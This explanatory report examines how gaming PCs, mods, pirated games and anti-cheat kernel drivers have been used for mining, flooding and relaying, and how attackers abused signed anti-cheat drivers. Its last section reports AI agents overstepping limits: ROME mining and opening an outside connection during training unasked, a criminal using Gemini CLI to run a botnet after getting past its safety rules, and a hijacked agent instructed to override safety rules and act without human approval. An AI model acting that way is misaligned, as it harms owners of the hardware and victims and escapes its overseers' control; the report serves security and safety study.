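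Games gave Mirai's creators their motive and many of their targets, but they did not build the botnet from gaming PCs. The three men pleaded guilty in December 2017, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases* lists wireless cameras, routers and digital video recorders among the compromised devices. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) puts the peak at 600,000 infections, mostly of such devices. Mirai therefore provides evidence about attacks on gaming services, but very little about how easily someone could build a botnet from gaming PCs.

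The MCCrash botnet attacked private *Minecraft* servers, but the people whose devices it first infected may or may not have played games. Microsoft (2022) traced those infections to people who had installed fake tools for getting Windows without paying.

Two mods for *Grand Theft Auto V* are a better example of players' own PCs taking part in an attack. Bisson (2015) reported in *GTA V Mods 'Angry Planes' and 'Noclip' Found to Contain Malware* that forum users had found malicious code in the mods in May 2015. One mod sent planes to attack the player, and the other let players walk through walls. The malware stole passwords, and The Escapist noted that it also had modules for flooding targets with traffic. According to CIO, a forum member who analysed the malware claimed that it had used his PC to attack a Twitch streamer.

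A mod site quoted by PC Gamer said that thousands of people had downloaded and run *Angry Planes*. That figure doesn't show how many PCs joined the attack, and the only public evidence for the attack is one player's account.

The biggest flooding botnets still consist of cheap household devices, and a gaming PC's graphics card would add nothing to their attacks. In March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four of these botnets, Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*, some of their attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, 27 times Mirai's record. SecurityWeek reports that the four had compromised more than 3 million devices, including video recorders, cameras and Wi-Fi routers.

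### Players' PCs as traffic relays

Pirated games played a clearer part in spreading relays. From May 2014 to July 2022, the service 911 S5 sold criminals the use of other people's internet connections. According to the FBI's *Guidance on the 911 S5 Residential Proxy Service* (2024), the service's operators packaged free VPN programs inside pirated video games and other software. A VPN sends a user's traffic through another computer to hide where it comes from. These programs also contained a hidden relay, and both the VPN and the relay were installed with the game without the victim's knowledge.

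The service's customers could then commit fraud or send bomb threats that seemed to come from the victim's home. The U.S. Department of Justice estimates that 560,000 fraudulent unemployment insurance claims came through the compromised IP addresses, with confirmed losses of more than $5.9 billion (*911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation*).

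The network covered over 19 million internet addresses, but this is not a count of PCs, because internet providers often change customers' addresses and one PC could account for several over eight years. The indictment refers to millions of home Windows computers. Some joined the network through VPN programs that people had chosen to install, and neither agency says how many joined through pirated games.

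The alleged operator, YunHe Wang, made about $99 million from sales between 2018 and July 2022, according to the indictment. That is roughly $1.8 million a month, compared with about $56,000 a month for Crackonosh. KrebsOnSecurity reported in 2022 that the service sold access to hundreds of thousands of Windows PCs daily. If the number on offer was between 200,000 and 900,000, each PC brought in $2 to $9 a month, compared with 25 cents to $3 for one infected with Crackonosh. The comparison is loose, because the daily figure excludes infected PCs that were switched off and the $99 million is income before expenses, but it suggests that a home internet connection can be worth more to criminals than the PC's processor.

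Relay networks can also help other botnets spread. Kimwolf abused them to expand, and took over roughly 2 million devices, according to SecurityWeek.

A smaller relay network consisted entirely of players' PCs. Doctor Web's *Study of the Belonard Trojan, exploiting zero-day vulnerabilities in Counter-Strike 1.6* (2019) describes a developer who charged game server owners to promote their servers. Players caught the Trojan by joining the developer's server, which exploited flaws in both the official game and pirated copies. The developer's website also offered a copy of the game containing the Trojan.

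Each infected PC then posed as one or more game servers in the public list. The fake servers appeared to respond quickly, so they rose to the top of the list. Anyone who picked one ended up on the malicious server and caught the malware. Of about 5,000 servers that Steam listed, 1,951 were fakes.

The number of PCs behind these servers is uncertain because one PC could appear as several servers. Doctor Web's antivirus found parts of the malware on 1,004 customers' devices. After Doctor Web had the malware's domains suspended, 127 infected copies of the game contacted a server the company had set up to count them. A fairly small group of home PCs may therefore have produced 39 percent of the game's server list.

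### What each use takes from the machine

Mining, flooding and relaying use different parts of a PC. The table gives the usual pattern for each.

| Use | Processor | Graphics card | Internet connection | Hours online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining on the processor | Heavy | None | Very little | As many as possible |
| Mining on the graphics card | Light | Heavy | Very little | As many idle hours as possible |
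| Flooding | Light | None | Heavy uploads in bursts | Only during attacks |
| Relaying traffic | Light | None | Varies with customers' traffic | Whenever customers want the address |

Only the two kinds of mining create a compute foothold, and they are also the only uses for which a gaming PC is much better than an old laptop. A miner exchanges small messages with its pool, so a slow connection is enough. Its income depends on the hardware and how many hours it runs. A player who games all evening and switches the PC off at night leaves few hours for a miner that runs only when the graphics card is idle.

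In a flooding attack, the number of machines and their upload speed matter most. An attack of 30 terabits per second would need 1.5 million home connections uploading at 20 megabits per second each, whatever hardware was attached. The machines can be idle for weeks as long as enough of them are online when the attack starts.

A PC used as a relay must stay online while customers send traffic through it, but its owner can usually keep playing. Relaying leaves the graphics card free, so an intruder could sell the PC's connection and mine on the same machine.

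## Anti-cheat drivers and access to the Windows kernel

Criminals can run miners and traffic relays on a PC in user mode, without kernel access. But an intruder with kernel access can shut down security software that would otherwise interfere. Anti-cheat drivers have this access on millions of gaming PCs, and criminals have exploited some of these drivers.

### Why anti-cheat software moved into the kernel

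Anti-cheat software has to work on PCs whose owners may want it to fail, whereas PC owners normally want their antivirus software to work. According to the University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market*, a cheater "will help the attack succeed rather than try to prevent it." Many buyers will switch off a security feature or install a driver if the seller of a cheat tells them to.

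At first, cheats and anti-cheat software both accessed the game's memory from user mode. Cheat developers then began to run code in the kernel, often by exploiting flaws in other companies' signed drivers. Riot Games' */dev/null*, which announced the company's plans for its own driver, explains that a user-mode scanner has to read memory through Windows, so a cheat in the kernel can intercept the request and return a harmless-looking result. Many cheats already had higher privileges than Riot's anti-cheat software. Riot added that a disturbing number of cheaters seemed happy to join "some guy's botnet" in exchange for an advantage in the game.

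*Why anti-cheat software utilize kernel drivers* (secret.club, 2020), written by reverse engineers who count themselves among the game hackers, agrees about this weakness and says that they had been exploiting it for years. A cheat could load a flawed driver and get into the kernel before the game started, and no user-mode program could then detect the cheat.

For the same reason, an anti-cheat driver that loads with the game may load too late, so Vanguard's loads with Windows. A Riot developer writing as mirageofpenguins explained in */dev* that the driver then sits idle, with no network connection, until the player opens one of Riot's games. It runs from startup so that it can confirm that nothing has tampered with Windows since then. Players can turn it off, but have to restart the PC before they can play again.

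Because Vanguard starts early, it can also stop flawed drivers from loading. When Riot launched it in 2020, the drivers it blocked included one for keyboard lighting that cheaters had been using to load their own code. This annoyed players who used the driver only for lighting, and Vanguard got a reputation for breaking keyboards.

### What the driver can observe

Researchers have documented anti-cheat software monitoring activity well beyond the game, though less than kernel access would allow. Dorner and Klausner found that FACEIT's driver has Windows notify it whenever a program starts or a driver loads. It collects this information from startup and sends it to FACEIT when the player opens the FACEIT client. BattlEye checks the windows open on the desktop and looks for ordinary applications such as 7-Zip and Visual Studio Code. It also monitors calls to and from the part of Windows that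 checks passwords at login, a part that malware often attacks.

Easy Anti-Cheat logs which drivers load or try to load and sends the log to its servers, whether or not it has detected signs of cheating. If it finds code in memory that belongs to no known program, it also sends the developers the text found there.

Riot maintains that Vanguard's driver collects nothing. Hymes, Hillick and colleagues (2020) wrote in *A message about Vanguard from our security privacy teams* that the driver only checks the state of the system, while a separate client in user mode looks for cheats and communicates with Riot. This is compatible with Dorner and Klausner's finding that Vanguard sends system information to Riot, because they assessed the whole product. Riot's promise about the driver therefore gives players little information about what the rest of the product collects.

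### How anti-cheat systems compare with rootkits

Dorner and Klausner took their seven criteria from research on rootkits and aimed to award a point only where the evidence was clear. They chose the four anti-cheat systems based on how many people played their games in January 2023 and how much controversy the systems had caused. They also scored Flame, a real rootkit that Kaspersky found in the Middle East in 2012.

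| Trait | BattlEye | Easy Anti-Cheat | FACEIT | Vanguard | Flame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evades detection or analysis | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disguises its own code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Starts with Windows or earlier | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gives outsiders remote access | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Sends information out | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulates network traffic | No | No | No | No | Yes |
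| Is hard to remove | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Score** | **3** | **2** | **5** | **4** | **5** |

They set the threshold at four points and judged FACEIT and Vanguard rootkit-like. They found only minor similarities to rootkits in BattlEye and Easy Anti-Cheat, but were also concerned about those two systems' practices.

FACEIT and Flame have the same score but share only three traits. Flame gave its operators remote access and manipulated network traffic, and FACEIT did neither. FACEIT scored instead for starting with Windows and for disguising its code. All four anti-cheat makers disguise their code to slow down cheat developers, while Flame's code was not disguised at all. Without the criterion for disguised code, Vanguard would score three.

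Some points are also debatable. FACEIT got a point for evasion mainly because it refuses to run inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer that researchers often use to study software). Easy Anti-Cheat also refuses but got no point for evasion, although FACEIT goes further by banning players who try. FACEIT got a point for being hard to remove because it lacked removal instructions, so traces might remain, but Dorner and Klausner did not report finding any.

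They covered only Windows, and had the least information about FACEIT and Vanguard, the two systems with the worst scores.

### Three ways to misuse anti-cheat software

Arguments about anti-cheat software often run together three risks that have different victims and call for different precautions.

| Who misuses it | Does the machine need the game? | What the attacker needs first | Confirmed public case |
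|---|---|---|---|
| An insider at the anti-cheat company | Yes | Control of the software or its updates | ESEA, 2013 |
| Malware that exploits a driver already on a player's PC | Yes | A program running on the PC | None found |
| An intruder who brings the driver along | No | Administrator rights | mhyprot2.sys, 2022; GameDriverX64.sys, reported in 2026 |

### ESEA and the insider risk

ESEA ran servers for games such as *Counter-Strike* and *Team Fortress 2*. Players paid $6.95 a month to compete there without cheaters and had to install anti-cheat software that gave the company full administrative access to their PCs.

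The New Jersey Attorney General's *Complaint* (2013) alleges that ESEA's software developer used this access to mine bitcoin on players' graphics processors from 12 to 30 April 2013. The code checked for mouse movement and ran only when the player was away. The developer allegedly sold the bitcoin and put the money in his own bank account.

A player who had examined the client's code exposed the scheme on 1 May in a forum post titled "WARNING YOU ARE BEING MINED". According to GameSpot's *E-Sports Entertainment agrees on settlement with the state of New Jersey*, the company first said the mining had earned $280, then raised the figure to $3,602.21. Zezima (2013) put the number of computers at about 14,000 in *State settles Bitcoin case vs. online gaming co*. The higher figure works out at about 26 cents per computer for less than three weeks of mining.

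Zezima reported that ESEA fired the employee it held responsible and disputed the state's account. According to the state's complaint, a co-founder supervised the developer, advised him and let him build the mining code on company time. The company and the co-founder settled while denying the allegations, so no court ruled on them. The settlement was for $1 million, but the state suspended $675,000 of it on condition of good behaviour. The remaining $325,000 was about 90 times what the mining had reportedly earned. ESEA also had to submit to independent privacy audits for ten years.

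This case counts as a compute foothold because the mining ran on players' PCs for weeks, though they had agreed to install the client only to catch cheats. The malicious code came through software they were already paying for, so nobody had to trick them into running anything new.

The complaint also describes separate code that tracked which programs players ran, even when the ESEA client was off. ESEA allegedly hid this code in its driver and set it to reload if the player tried to remove it. Employees copied files from players' PCs at least several times. The complaint mentions the driver only when discussing the monitoring, and attributes the mining to the company's software in general. The best-documented case of mining through anti-cheat software therefore seems to have depended more on the company's trusted position than on kernel access.

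According to the state, ESEA did not restrict the developer's or the co-founder's access and had no procedures for catching abuse. An outsider who broke into a company like this could abuse the same kind of access. Dorner and Klausner warn that attackers could reach the kernel by hijacking the feature that lets Riot disable or uninstall Vanguard remotely. They do not cite a case of this happening.

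### Flaws in a driver on the player's own PC

An anti-cheat driver normally takes instructions from the rest of the anti-cheat software. If it fails to check where an instruction comes from, other programs on the PC can use the driver's privileges too. Malware in a mod could exploit such a driver to take control of the whole PC without the player having to approve anything.

In *Next Level Cheating And Leveling Up Mitigations*, StJohn (2014) told a security conference that anti-cheat software "creates additional attack surface" and predicted that the fight with cheaters would move into the kernel.

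The driver of XIGNCODE3, an anti-cheat product from Wellbia, let any program on a PC gain full access to other programs, according to *CVE-2026-3609* (GCVE, May 2026), an entry in a database of software flaws. A Korean notice had already covered the flaw in an older version of the driver, but Wellbia had not fully fixed it.

In July, the CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published *Multiple local privilege escalation vulnerabilities in Little Orbits GameFirst Anti-Cheat* (2026). It warned that a user with few privileges could exploit the anti-cheat driver to crash the PC or take it over. The center had tried to notify the publisher, Little Orbit, on 14 May but could not reach it. No fix was available, so the center advised people to disable or remove games that use the driver.

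There seems to be no confirmed public case of malware exploiting an anti-cheat driver that a player had installed with a game. In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted that a demonstration of an attack on XIGNCODE3 existed, but it did not record any real attacks. OffSeq, which tracks one of the GameFirst flaws on its page *CVE-2026-12168*, had found no reports of exploitation by 14 November. Its sensors had recorded no attack traffic either, but this is weak evidence, because an attacker exploits the flaw from a program already on the PC and need not send recognisable traffic across the internet.

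The lack of cases is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because few people would hire an investigator to find out how malware took over a home PC. But criminals also have reasons not to bother with them. An infostealer can take browser passwords without kernel access, many players will approve a request for administrator rights if a download page tells them to, and a flaw in one company's driver works only against people who play games that use it.

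### Drivers on machines that never had the game

Intruders can bring a driver with them, so they don't depend on what the victim has installed. Trend Micro's *Ransomware Actor Abuses Genshin Impact Anti-Cheat Driver to Kill Antivirus* describes an attack in the last week of July 2022 on an organisation whose security software was properly configured. The attackers used mhyprot2.sys, the anti-cheat driver from the role-playing game *Genshin Impact*. The driver worked without the game, and Windows accepted it because it had a valid signature.

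Before the driver appeared, the attackers had gained control of administrator accounts and reached the server that managed the organisation's network. They used the driver to stop the antivirus software, then tried to install ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand money to restore them. Their first attempts failed even though the antivirus software was stopped, but a later one worked, and they prepared to spread the ransomware to other computers.

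These attackers already had administrator rights, but security software commonly protects itself even against administrators. The driver helped them get past this remaining protection.

Others had discovered the flaw before them. The driver dates from August 2020, a month before the game's release, and players soon noticed that it remained on the PC after they uninstalled the game and that other programs could use its privileges. A researcher, Kento Oki, reported the problem to the developer, miHoYo, which did not acknowledge it as a vulnerability or provide a fix.

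A fix would have helped only partly, because anyone who kept the old driver could still use it, and its signature was still valid when Trend Micro published its findings. Revoking a signature is the usual response to a stolen signing key, but this was a genuine driver that miHoYo had signed itself. Removing the game and its driver from a player's computer would not have made anyone else safer, because the attackers brought their own copy.

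Trend Micro considered such signed drivers rare at the time, but criminals have since exploited at least one more from a game. *Interlock Ransomware* (Deveraturda, Betts and colleagues), published in January 2026, describes the security company Fortinet's research on the Interlock ransomware group's new methods. The group's tool Hotta Killer exploited a previously unknown flaw in an anti-cheat driver, GameDriverX64.sys, according to SC Media's *Interlock ransomware bolsters stealth in new attacks*. The driver came from the game company Hotta (Beardslee, 2026, *CVE-2025-61155 and Interlock ransomware*).

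NVD's *CVE-2025-61155 Detail*, the official US entry for the flaw, explains that the driver did not check where its instructions came from, so an ordinary program could make it shut down other programs. Sophos' *GOLD EMBRACE* reports that Interlock used the tool immediately before encrypting a victim's files. According to Beardslee, the group had claimed more than 60 victims since September 2024, but that total does not show how often it used the driver. Its targets included hospitals, schools and defence organisations. As with mhyprot2.sys, people who had never played the game were at risk.

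Anti-cheat drivers are only a small part of this problem. *Watching the Watchers* (Collins, Muench and Chothia, 2025) lists several other flawed drivers that criminals have used, including one from the hardware maker Gigabyte. In most of these examples, the criminals again wanted to disable security software or install ransomware, but one Trojan used a flawed driver while installing cryptocurrency-mining software.

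### What kernel access adds to a foothold

Kernel access gives an intruder control and concealment but adds no computing power, because a PC has the same processor and graphics card whether a program runs in user mode or in the kernel. At most, a driver can change settings to make those chips run somewhat faster.

Concealment can still make a foothold more valuable by helping it last longer, which matters a great deal for mining but may not matter at all for a job that takes one evening.

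Bringing a flawed driver onto a gaming PC also carries a risk of detection that doesn't arise on an office PC, because anti-cheat software looks for these drivers, which cheaters use too. Dorner and Klausner found that BattlEye closes the game and sends a report if it finds a driver on its blocklist. A player whose game suddenly won't start has good reason to check the PC, even if they might never have noticed a slow miner.

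### The dispute over kernel access

Game companies argue that cheating is too common for them to manage with weaker tools. Before Riot extended Vanguard to *League of Legends* in 2024, mirageofpenguins reported that as many as 1 in 15 games worldwide contained a bot or a player using a script, which automates moves such as dodging. In some regions it was 1 in 5. Players who used scripts well won about 80 percent of their ranked games.

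These are Riot's own figures, from a post meant to win players over. They count affected games rather than individual cheaters. Each game normally has ten players, so if most affected games had a single cheater, cheaters filled fewer than 1 percent of player slots worldwide. But one cheater can spoil the game for the other nine, so players probably notice cheating about as often as Riot reports.

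Independent tests give the companies some support. For *Anti-Cheat*, Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024) ran 14 tests of the defences in 11 shooting games, for example by changing a game's files or trying to run code in the kernel. *Valorant*, with Vanguard, came first, followed by *Fortnite*, which used both Easy Anti-Cheat and BattlEye. The researchers also checked for 37 days whether cheats on sale were working. Cheats for *Valorant* were available 50 percent of the time on average, compared with 86.2 percent for *Counter-Strike 2*, whose anti-cheat software runs in user mode. Cheats also cost more for games with stronger defences.

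A driver doesn't guarantee strong defences. *Call of Duty: Warzone* had one, but it detected none of the kernel tests, and the game ranked below *Overwatch 2*, which had no driver. Sellers offered cheats for all 11 games. With so few games, the researchers could not separate the effect of a driver from that of other measures, such as strict bans. Some cheaters have also moved to add-on hardware that reads the PC's memory directly, which is hard to detect even from the kernel.

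Critics object to the privacy and security risks of kernel drivers. OSNews' *How kernel anti-cheats work* complains about needing "proprietary rootkits just to play competitive multiplayer games." Alangari and Alharbi (2025) reviewed 88 papers in *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* and concluded that kernel drivers provide more visibility than other defences but pose greater risks to privacy and stability. They also describe a legal analysis by Greidanus, who argues that under EU privacy law a company generally needs a player's informed consent to scan beyond the game itself, and who found that most companies' policies describe their anti-cheat software only vaguely.

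The main alternative to kernel drivers is to do more on the game's server, where players can't tamper with anything. Alangari and Alharbi cite a rating by Lehtonen, who gave servers that check everything a player's PC sends them top marks for both resistance to tampering and lack of intrusion. Kernel drivers got three out of four for resistance to tampering and two for lack of intrusion. As mirageofpenguins points out, *League of Legends* already has such a server. It can reject an impossible move, but it struggles to catch a script that makes only legal moves and makes them faster and more accurately than a person could. Servers can look for statistical signs of this, though cheat developers can make their software play more like a human.

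The companies' defense on privacy is stronger than critics usually allow. Riot says that a driver gives it no surveillance ability it didn't already have, and the ESEA case supports this. New Jersey attributed ESEA's ability to take screenshots and copy players' files to full administrative access, so moving anti-cheat software back to user mode would not stop a company from spying on its customers.

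The security objection is harder to answer. A flaw in a signed driver can give an attacker access to the kernel, which a flaw in a user-mode program normally does not. It can even help criminals attack a hospital that has never had the game on its computers. Hymes and colleagues wrote that experts inside and outside Riot had reviewed Vanguard, and that the company would pay researchers who found flaws in it. These precautions are sensible, but they protect people only from flaws in Riot's driver. By contrast, miHoYo did not acknowledge a reported flaw, and the CERT Coordination Center could not reach Little Orbit.

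Anti-cheat software also protects players from some attacks. In their 2025 talk, Collins and colleagues noted that several anti-cheat products block drivers that criminals have used, and argued that anti-cheat developers respond faster than makers of security software. They also claimed that a system is never as safe as when its user is playing *Fortnite* or *Valorant*. That was rhetoric for a conference audience, and the protection in *Fortnite* largely ends when the player closes the game.

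According to the same talk, Vanguard turns off a Windows feature that checks the kernel for tampering, to make room for its own defences. Players therefore get Riot's protection in place of some of Microsoft's. Riot's may well be better at catching cheats, but the company keeps much of its design secret, so outsiders have trouble judging whether it also makes players safer from malware.

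## Cases of AI agents taking or seeking computing power

As far as anyone knows, people ran all the gaming attacks described so far, including those where a language model wrote some of the code. AI agents have played a larger part in a few incidents outside gaming. In 2025 the developers of one agent reported that it had mined cryptocurrency on their hardware during training without being asked to. In spring 2026 a criminal used an AI agent to run his botnet. That summer, attackers tried to use a stranger's AI model to power an agent built to find victims and install miners on their machines. None of the published accounts of these incidents involves a mod, a cheat or an anti-cheat driver.

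### An agent that mined during its own training

ROME is an AI model built to work as an agent on programming and other computer tasks. Its developers' paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes how they made it from one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and trained it on more than a million recorded attempts at tasks.

Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which the agent gets a task, such as repairing a bug, and works on it in a sandbox by issuing commands and reading the results. Software then scores the attempt, often by testing the code, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Over many rounds, the agent can pick up ways of working that nobody showed it. So many attempts run at once that the developers cannot read them all as they happen.

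Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some alerts were for attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and others were for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as badly configured network limits or an outside break-in, but the alerts recurred at irregular times over several training runs.

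The developers then compared the times of the alerts with their training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to it. According to the paper, the agent had diverted graphics processors from training to mining. It had also opened a connection from a cloud machine to an outside address, of a kind that can give an outsider remote access.

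None of the tasks the developers had set for the agent called for mining or outside connections. The computing power belonged to the developers. They learned of the problem from the firewall, and according to the paper, their training curves had shown no earlier sign of it. Their sandbox system is designed to limit each agent's network access, but the paper does not explain how the traffic got past those limits.

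The ROME incident is the clearest reported case of an agent taking computing power without being asked. ROME already had access to hardware that its developers had provided, so it did not need to break into a stranger's machine. The incident is evidence that an agent may misuse computing power within its reach, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent could gain access to someone else's PC.

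The developers concluded that the mining and the outside connection were "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools under reinforcement learning. Their evidence is that these actions were neither requested in a prompt nor required for a task. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the agent was following instructions, but doesn't establish the cause. An instrumental action helps achieve some other goal, and the developers do not explain how mining could have raised the agent's score on a programming task. They also report no experiment, such as repeating the training with a different scoring system, that would show whether reinforcement learning produced the behaviour.

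At least two other explanations are possible. First, the agent may have run somebody else's miner. The developers built training tasks from more than 20,000 GitHub repositories, and installing and running a project with a hidden miner would have produced much the same traffic. The outside connection is harder to explain this way, since the paper describes the agent as both setting it up and using it. Second, the agent may have been imitating text written by people. Public code and forum posts contain plenty of mining commands, and a model might repeat them in the wrong place without pursuing a goal.

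The agent's commands would help to decide between these explanations, but the account does not include them. It also omits how many processors the agent diverted, for how long, how much it mined and whose wallet would have received the money. The wallet address would be especially informative, because an address belonging to a known criminal would mean the agent had probably run or copied existing malware, while a wallet the agent had created would suggest a more deliberate attempt to earn money.

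The team used the incident to design further training for ROME. They hid traps in ordinary programming tasks, such as a malicious file in a project or an apparent shortcut that involved changing protected system files, and paired these tasks with examples of safe solutions. The released version therefore presumably had safety training that the agent in the incident lacked.

According to Red Sky Alliance's *Four Disclosures, One Pattern*, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed in mid-2026 that models under test had reached other organisations' systems without consent. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that people had set the goals in such incidents, while the agents improvised ways to pursue them.

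### One criminal, an AI agent and eight dental-clinic PCs

Gemini CLI is a Google program that lets the Gemini model read files, write code and run commands on a user's computer. Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* analyses more than 200 logged sessions in which a Russian-speaking criminal known as bandcampro used the program between 19 March and 21 April 2026. He controlled eight PCs in a dental clinic and had access to the clinic's database.

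He ran this botnet by instructing the agent in plain Russian. He asked which machines were online, or what files were on the doctor's PC, and the agent sent the necessary commands and reported back. According to Trend Micro, he never typed a command into the botnet's control system himself.

The title refers to an episode on 23 March. Firewalls and antivirus software had begun to block connections between the infected PCs and his server, so he decided to move the botnet to a new server with a different design. He first had the AI write a guide to the existing system, then started a session and told the agent to study the migration. Six minutes later the new server was running, and the agent had fixed several errors without his help.

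The "six minutes" covers only the installation of the server, and recovering the botnet took longer. When he returned from a break about an hour and a half later, none of the clinic's PCs had connected. The agent eventually found that traffic was still going to both the old server and the new one, and told him to shut down the old one. He regained control of the PCs at 15:22, two hours and forty minutes after he had started, which is still quick for one person.

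Trend Micro estimates that the agent did all the coding, ran all the commands, and did 90 percent of the troubleshooting and 80 percent of the design. The agent also wrote 89 percent of the text in the logs. The report gives the AI's word count as twelve times the man's, but an 89 percent share would be about eight times, so these figures are best taken as approximate.

They also measure who did the work, not who controlled it. A person can start an hour of work with a one-line order and still decide what the work is for. The agent made 59 unprompted suggestions during the server move alone, and at one point it suggested a use for an idle PC in the botnet. But bandcampro set the goals throughout, so this is a case of a criminal using AI as a tool, even though the AI did most of the work.

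Trend Micro warns that files like bandcampro's guide, only a few pages long, could let people without technical skill run a botnet. The logs can't be used to test this, because he already had a working botnet when he asked for the guide. They do show that an experienced criminal can now replace a lost server with much less effort, so the authorities achieve less by shutting one down.

The agent refused to build him a program that would spread by itself and infect as many machines as possible, a request that matters a great deal for computing power. It refused even after he presented the target as a test system, although he had already got past the model's safety rules for much of his other work. When he could not get around a refusal, he generally moved on to something else. The safeguards were inconsistent, however, and on several other occasions the agent refused a job and then suggested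 how he could do it by hand.

This botnet does not meet the definition of a compute foothold. The clinic's PCs gave him access to data, and Trend Micro does not report that he used them for mining or other computing work. Google's data centres ran the model, and a rented server ran the control software. He could have told the agent to install a miner as easily as he asked it for a list of files, but at Crackonosh's average of about $9 per PC, eight ordinary PCs would have earned him only about $72.

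He had to move because security software had detected the old connections. Trend Micro discovered the agent's role from the session logs, but does not say how it obtained them or how the clinic's PCs first became infected.

### Attack tools that run on other people's AI models

An AI server left open to the internet will answer requests from anyone who finds it. Many such servers run Ollama, a program for using open-weight models on one's own hardware. The cloud security company Sysdig cites a count of roughly 175,000 publicly exposed copies of Ollama in more than 130 countries. Some of these could be on gaming PCs, since Ollama works on home computers.

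Security researchers call the unauthorised use of someone else's AI model "LLMjacking", after the large language models that chatbots use. In the mildest cases, a stranger runs a chatbot at the owner's expense. The security company Zenity's *Bring your own agent hijacking exposed AI backends to power offensive operations* describes more serious ones. Between March and May 2026, three separate operators connected their own tools to decoy AI servers that Zenity had set up. Two of the tools were autonomous programs for penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The third was OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with added instructions to stop it refusing requests. Its operator was using it to work out how websites functioned.

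On 12 June, Sysdig observed an attacker using an exposed AI model to direct an automated hacking tool. Security companies noticed all four cases. In each one, a person chose the goal and the tool and took only the inference from someone else.

Symantec, another security company, described a more ambitious design on 21 October. The company had set up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service (Poireault, 2026, *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*). During the summer, attackers sent it the full instructions for an agent, apparently believing that a working model would carry them out.

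The agent's job was to scan the internet for targets, break into them through flaws in common web software, steal databases and passwords, install cryptocurrency miners, and reinfect systems it had already compromised. Symantec researchers Priti More and Susmit Yenkar found that its instructions allowed up to 100,000 steps "without asking a human for approval" (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*).

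The operators meant to take computing power from two groups of people. The agent would use other people's exposed AI servers for the inference it needed to plan its attacks, and the mining would take place on the machines it broke into. The agent was therefore not designed to turn AI servers into miners simply because they were exposed, although it could presumably have broken into an AI server with a flaw in its web software and used it for mining too.

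Symantec did not see the agent decide anything, because the honeypot recorded the instructions without running any of the attackers' tools. The evidence shows what the operators wanted a model to do and that they were trying to put the plan into practice, but not whether the agent ever worked on another server or infected any machine.

On paper, people made the biggest decisions. They set the goal, supplied about 74 tools and wrote instructions meant to override the safety rules of commercial models. The model was supposed to plan the attack and choose a tool for each step, while the tools did the scanning, the break-ins and the mining. If the system worked as designed, it would be an agent that people released to take over machines. Symantec considers none of the techniques new, but expects that combining them in one agent will let less skilled attackers run broad campaigns.

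The limit of 100,000 steps reflects what the operators hoped for and isn't evidence that a model could run that long. One of bandcampro's attempts to break into a company failed because the session grew so long that the model lost track of what it was doing. Newer models can work for longer, but anyone who relies on hijacked servers has to use whatever models those servers offer. Some servers will run small models, while others will pass requests to a leading AI developer through a company's paid account. The operators probably put so much effort into getting around commercial safety rules because of this second kind of server.

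A day after the instructions arrived, the honeypot received a second request from a different address, with a disguised script to install and hide XMRig, the Monero miner that Crackonosh used. The honeypot did not run this script either. Markovic reports that the script seems to have been written for camera servers. Like Crackonosh's operators, these attackers did not need powerful graphics cards.

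The honeypot logged more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most requests were scans for AI servers, attempts to use stolen access keys, or searches for exposed configuration files. The number indicates strong demand for other people's AI services, but it does not show how many attackers had this agent.

Mining on the machines of the agent's victims would create compute footholds, but borrowing an exposed model would not, strictly speaking. The intruder only sends requests to software that the owner installed and runs no unauthorised code on the machine. The requests still use the owner's processing time or, if the server passes them to a commercial model, add to the owner's fees. The operator gets free inference without opening an account that an AI company could trace or close.

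### No known route through gaming software

The table compares how the agents or their operators reached the computing power they used, and who found out.

| Case | Who set the goal | Whose computing power | Route to it | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, reported in 2025 | Developers set the tasks, but nobody asked for mining | The developers' | The agent was already working there | A cloud firewall, then the developers |
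| Gemini CLI botnet, March–April 2026 | A criminal | Google's and a rented server's; the clinic's PCs supplied data | Unpublished for the clinic's PCs | Trend Micro |
| Three tools on hijacked models, March–May 2026 | Three operators | Zenity's decoy servers | Open AI servers | Zenity |
| Hacking tool on a hijacked model, June 2026 | An attacker | An exposed AI server's | Open AI server | Sysdig |
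| Mining agent, summer 2026 | Its operators | Exposed AI servers for planning and other victims for mining (both intended) | Open AI servers and flaws in web software | Symantec |

None of the known routes was a mod, a cheat or an anti-cheat driver. Only the route into the clinic is unknown. An employee could in principle have infected it by installing a game, but nothing in Trend Micro's account suggests this. No agent in these accounts is reported to have copied its own model to another machine, though researchers have tried this in laboratory tests.

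The closest case from gaming is the mining campaign that Tyagi analysed. Its disguises included fake mods and cheats, and AI apparently wrote some of its code, but no AI agent is known to have been involved.

The lack of a gaming case is weaker evidence than it may seem because of how these incidents were discovered. Zenity and Symantec used decoys that imitated AI servers, so they could catch only attackers looking for them. ROME's developers had a commercial firewall and a full record of their agent's actions. Trend Micro had the criminal's conversations with the AI. Investigators rarely have anything comparable for a home gaming PC, so an antivirus company that found an agent's miner on one would probably record it as an ordinary infection.

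## Laboratory tests of models that copy themselves to other machines

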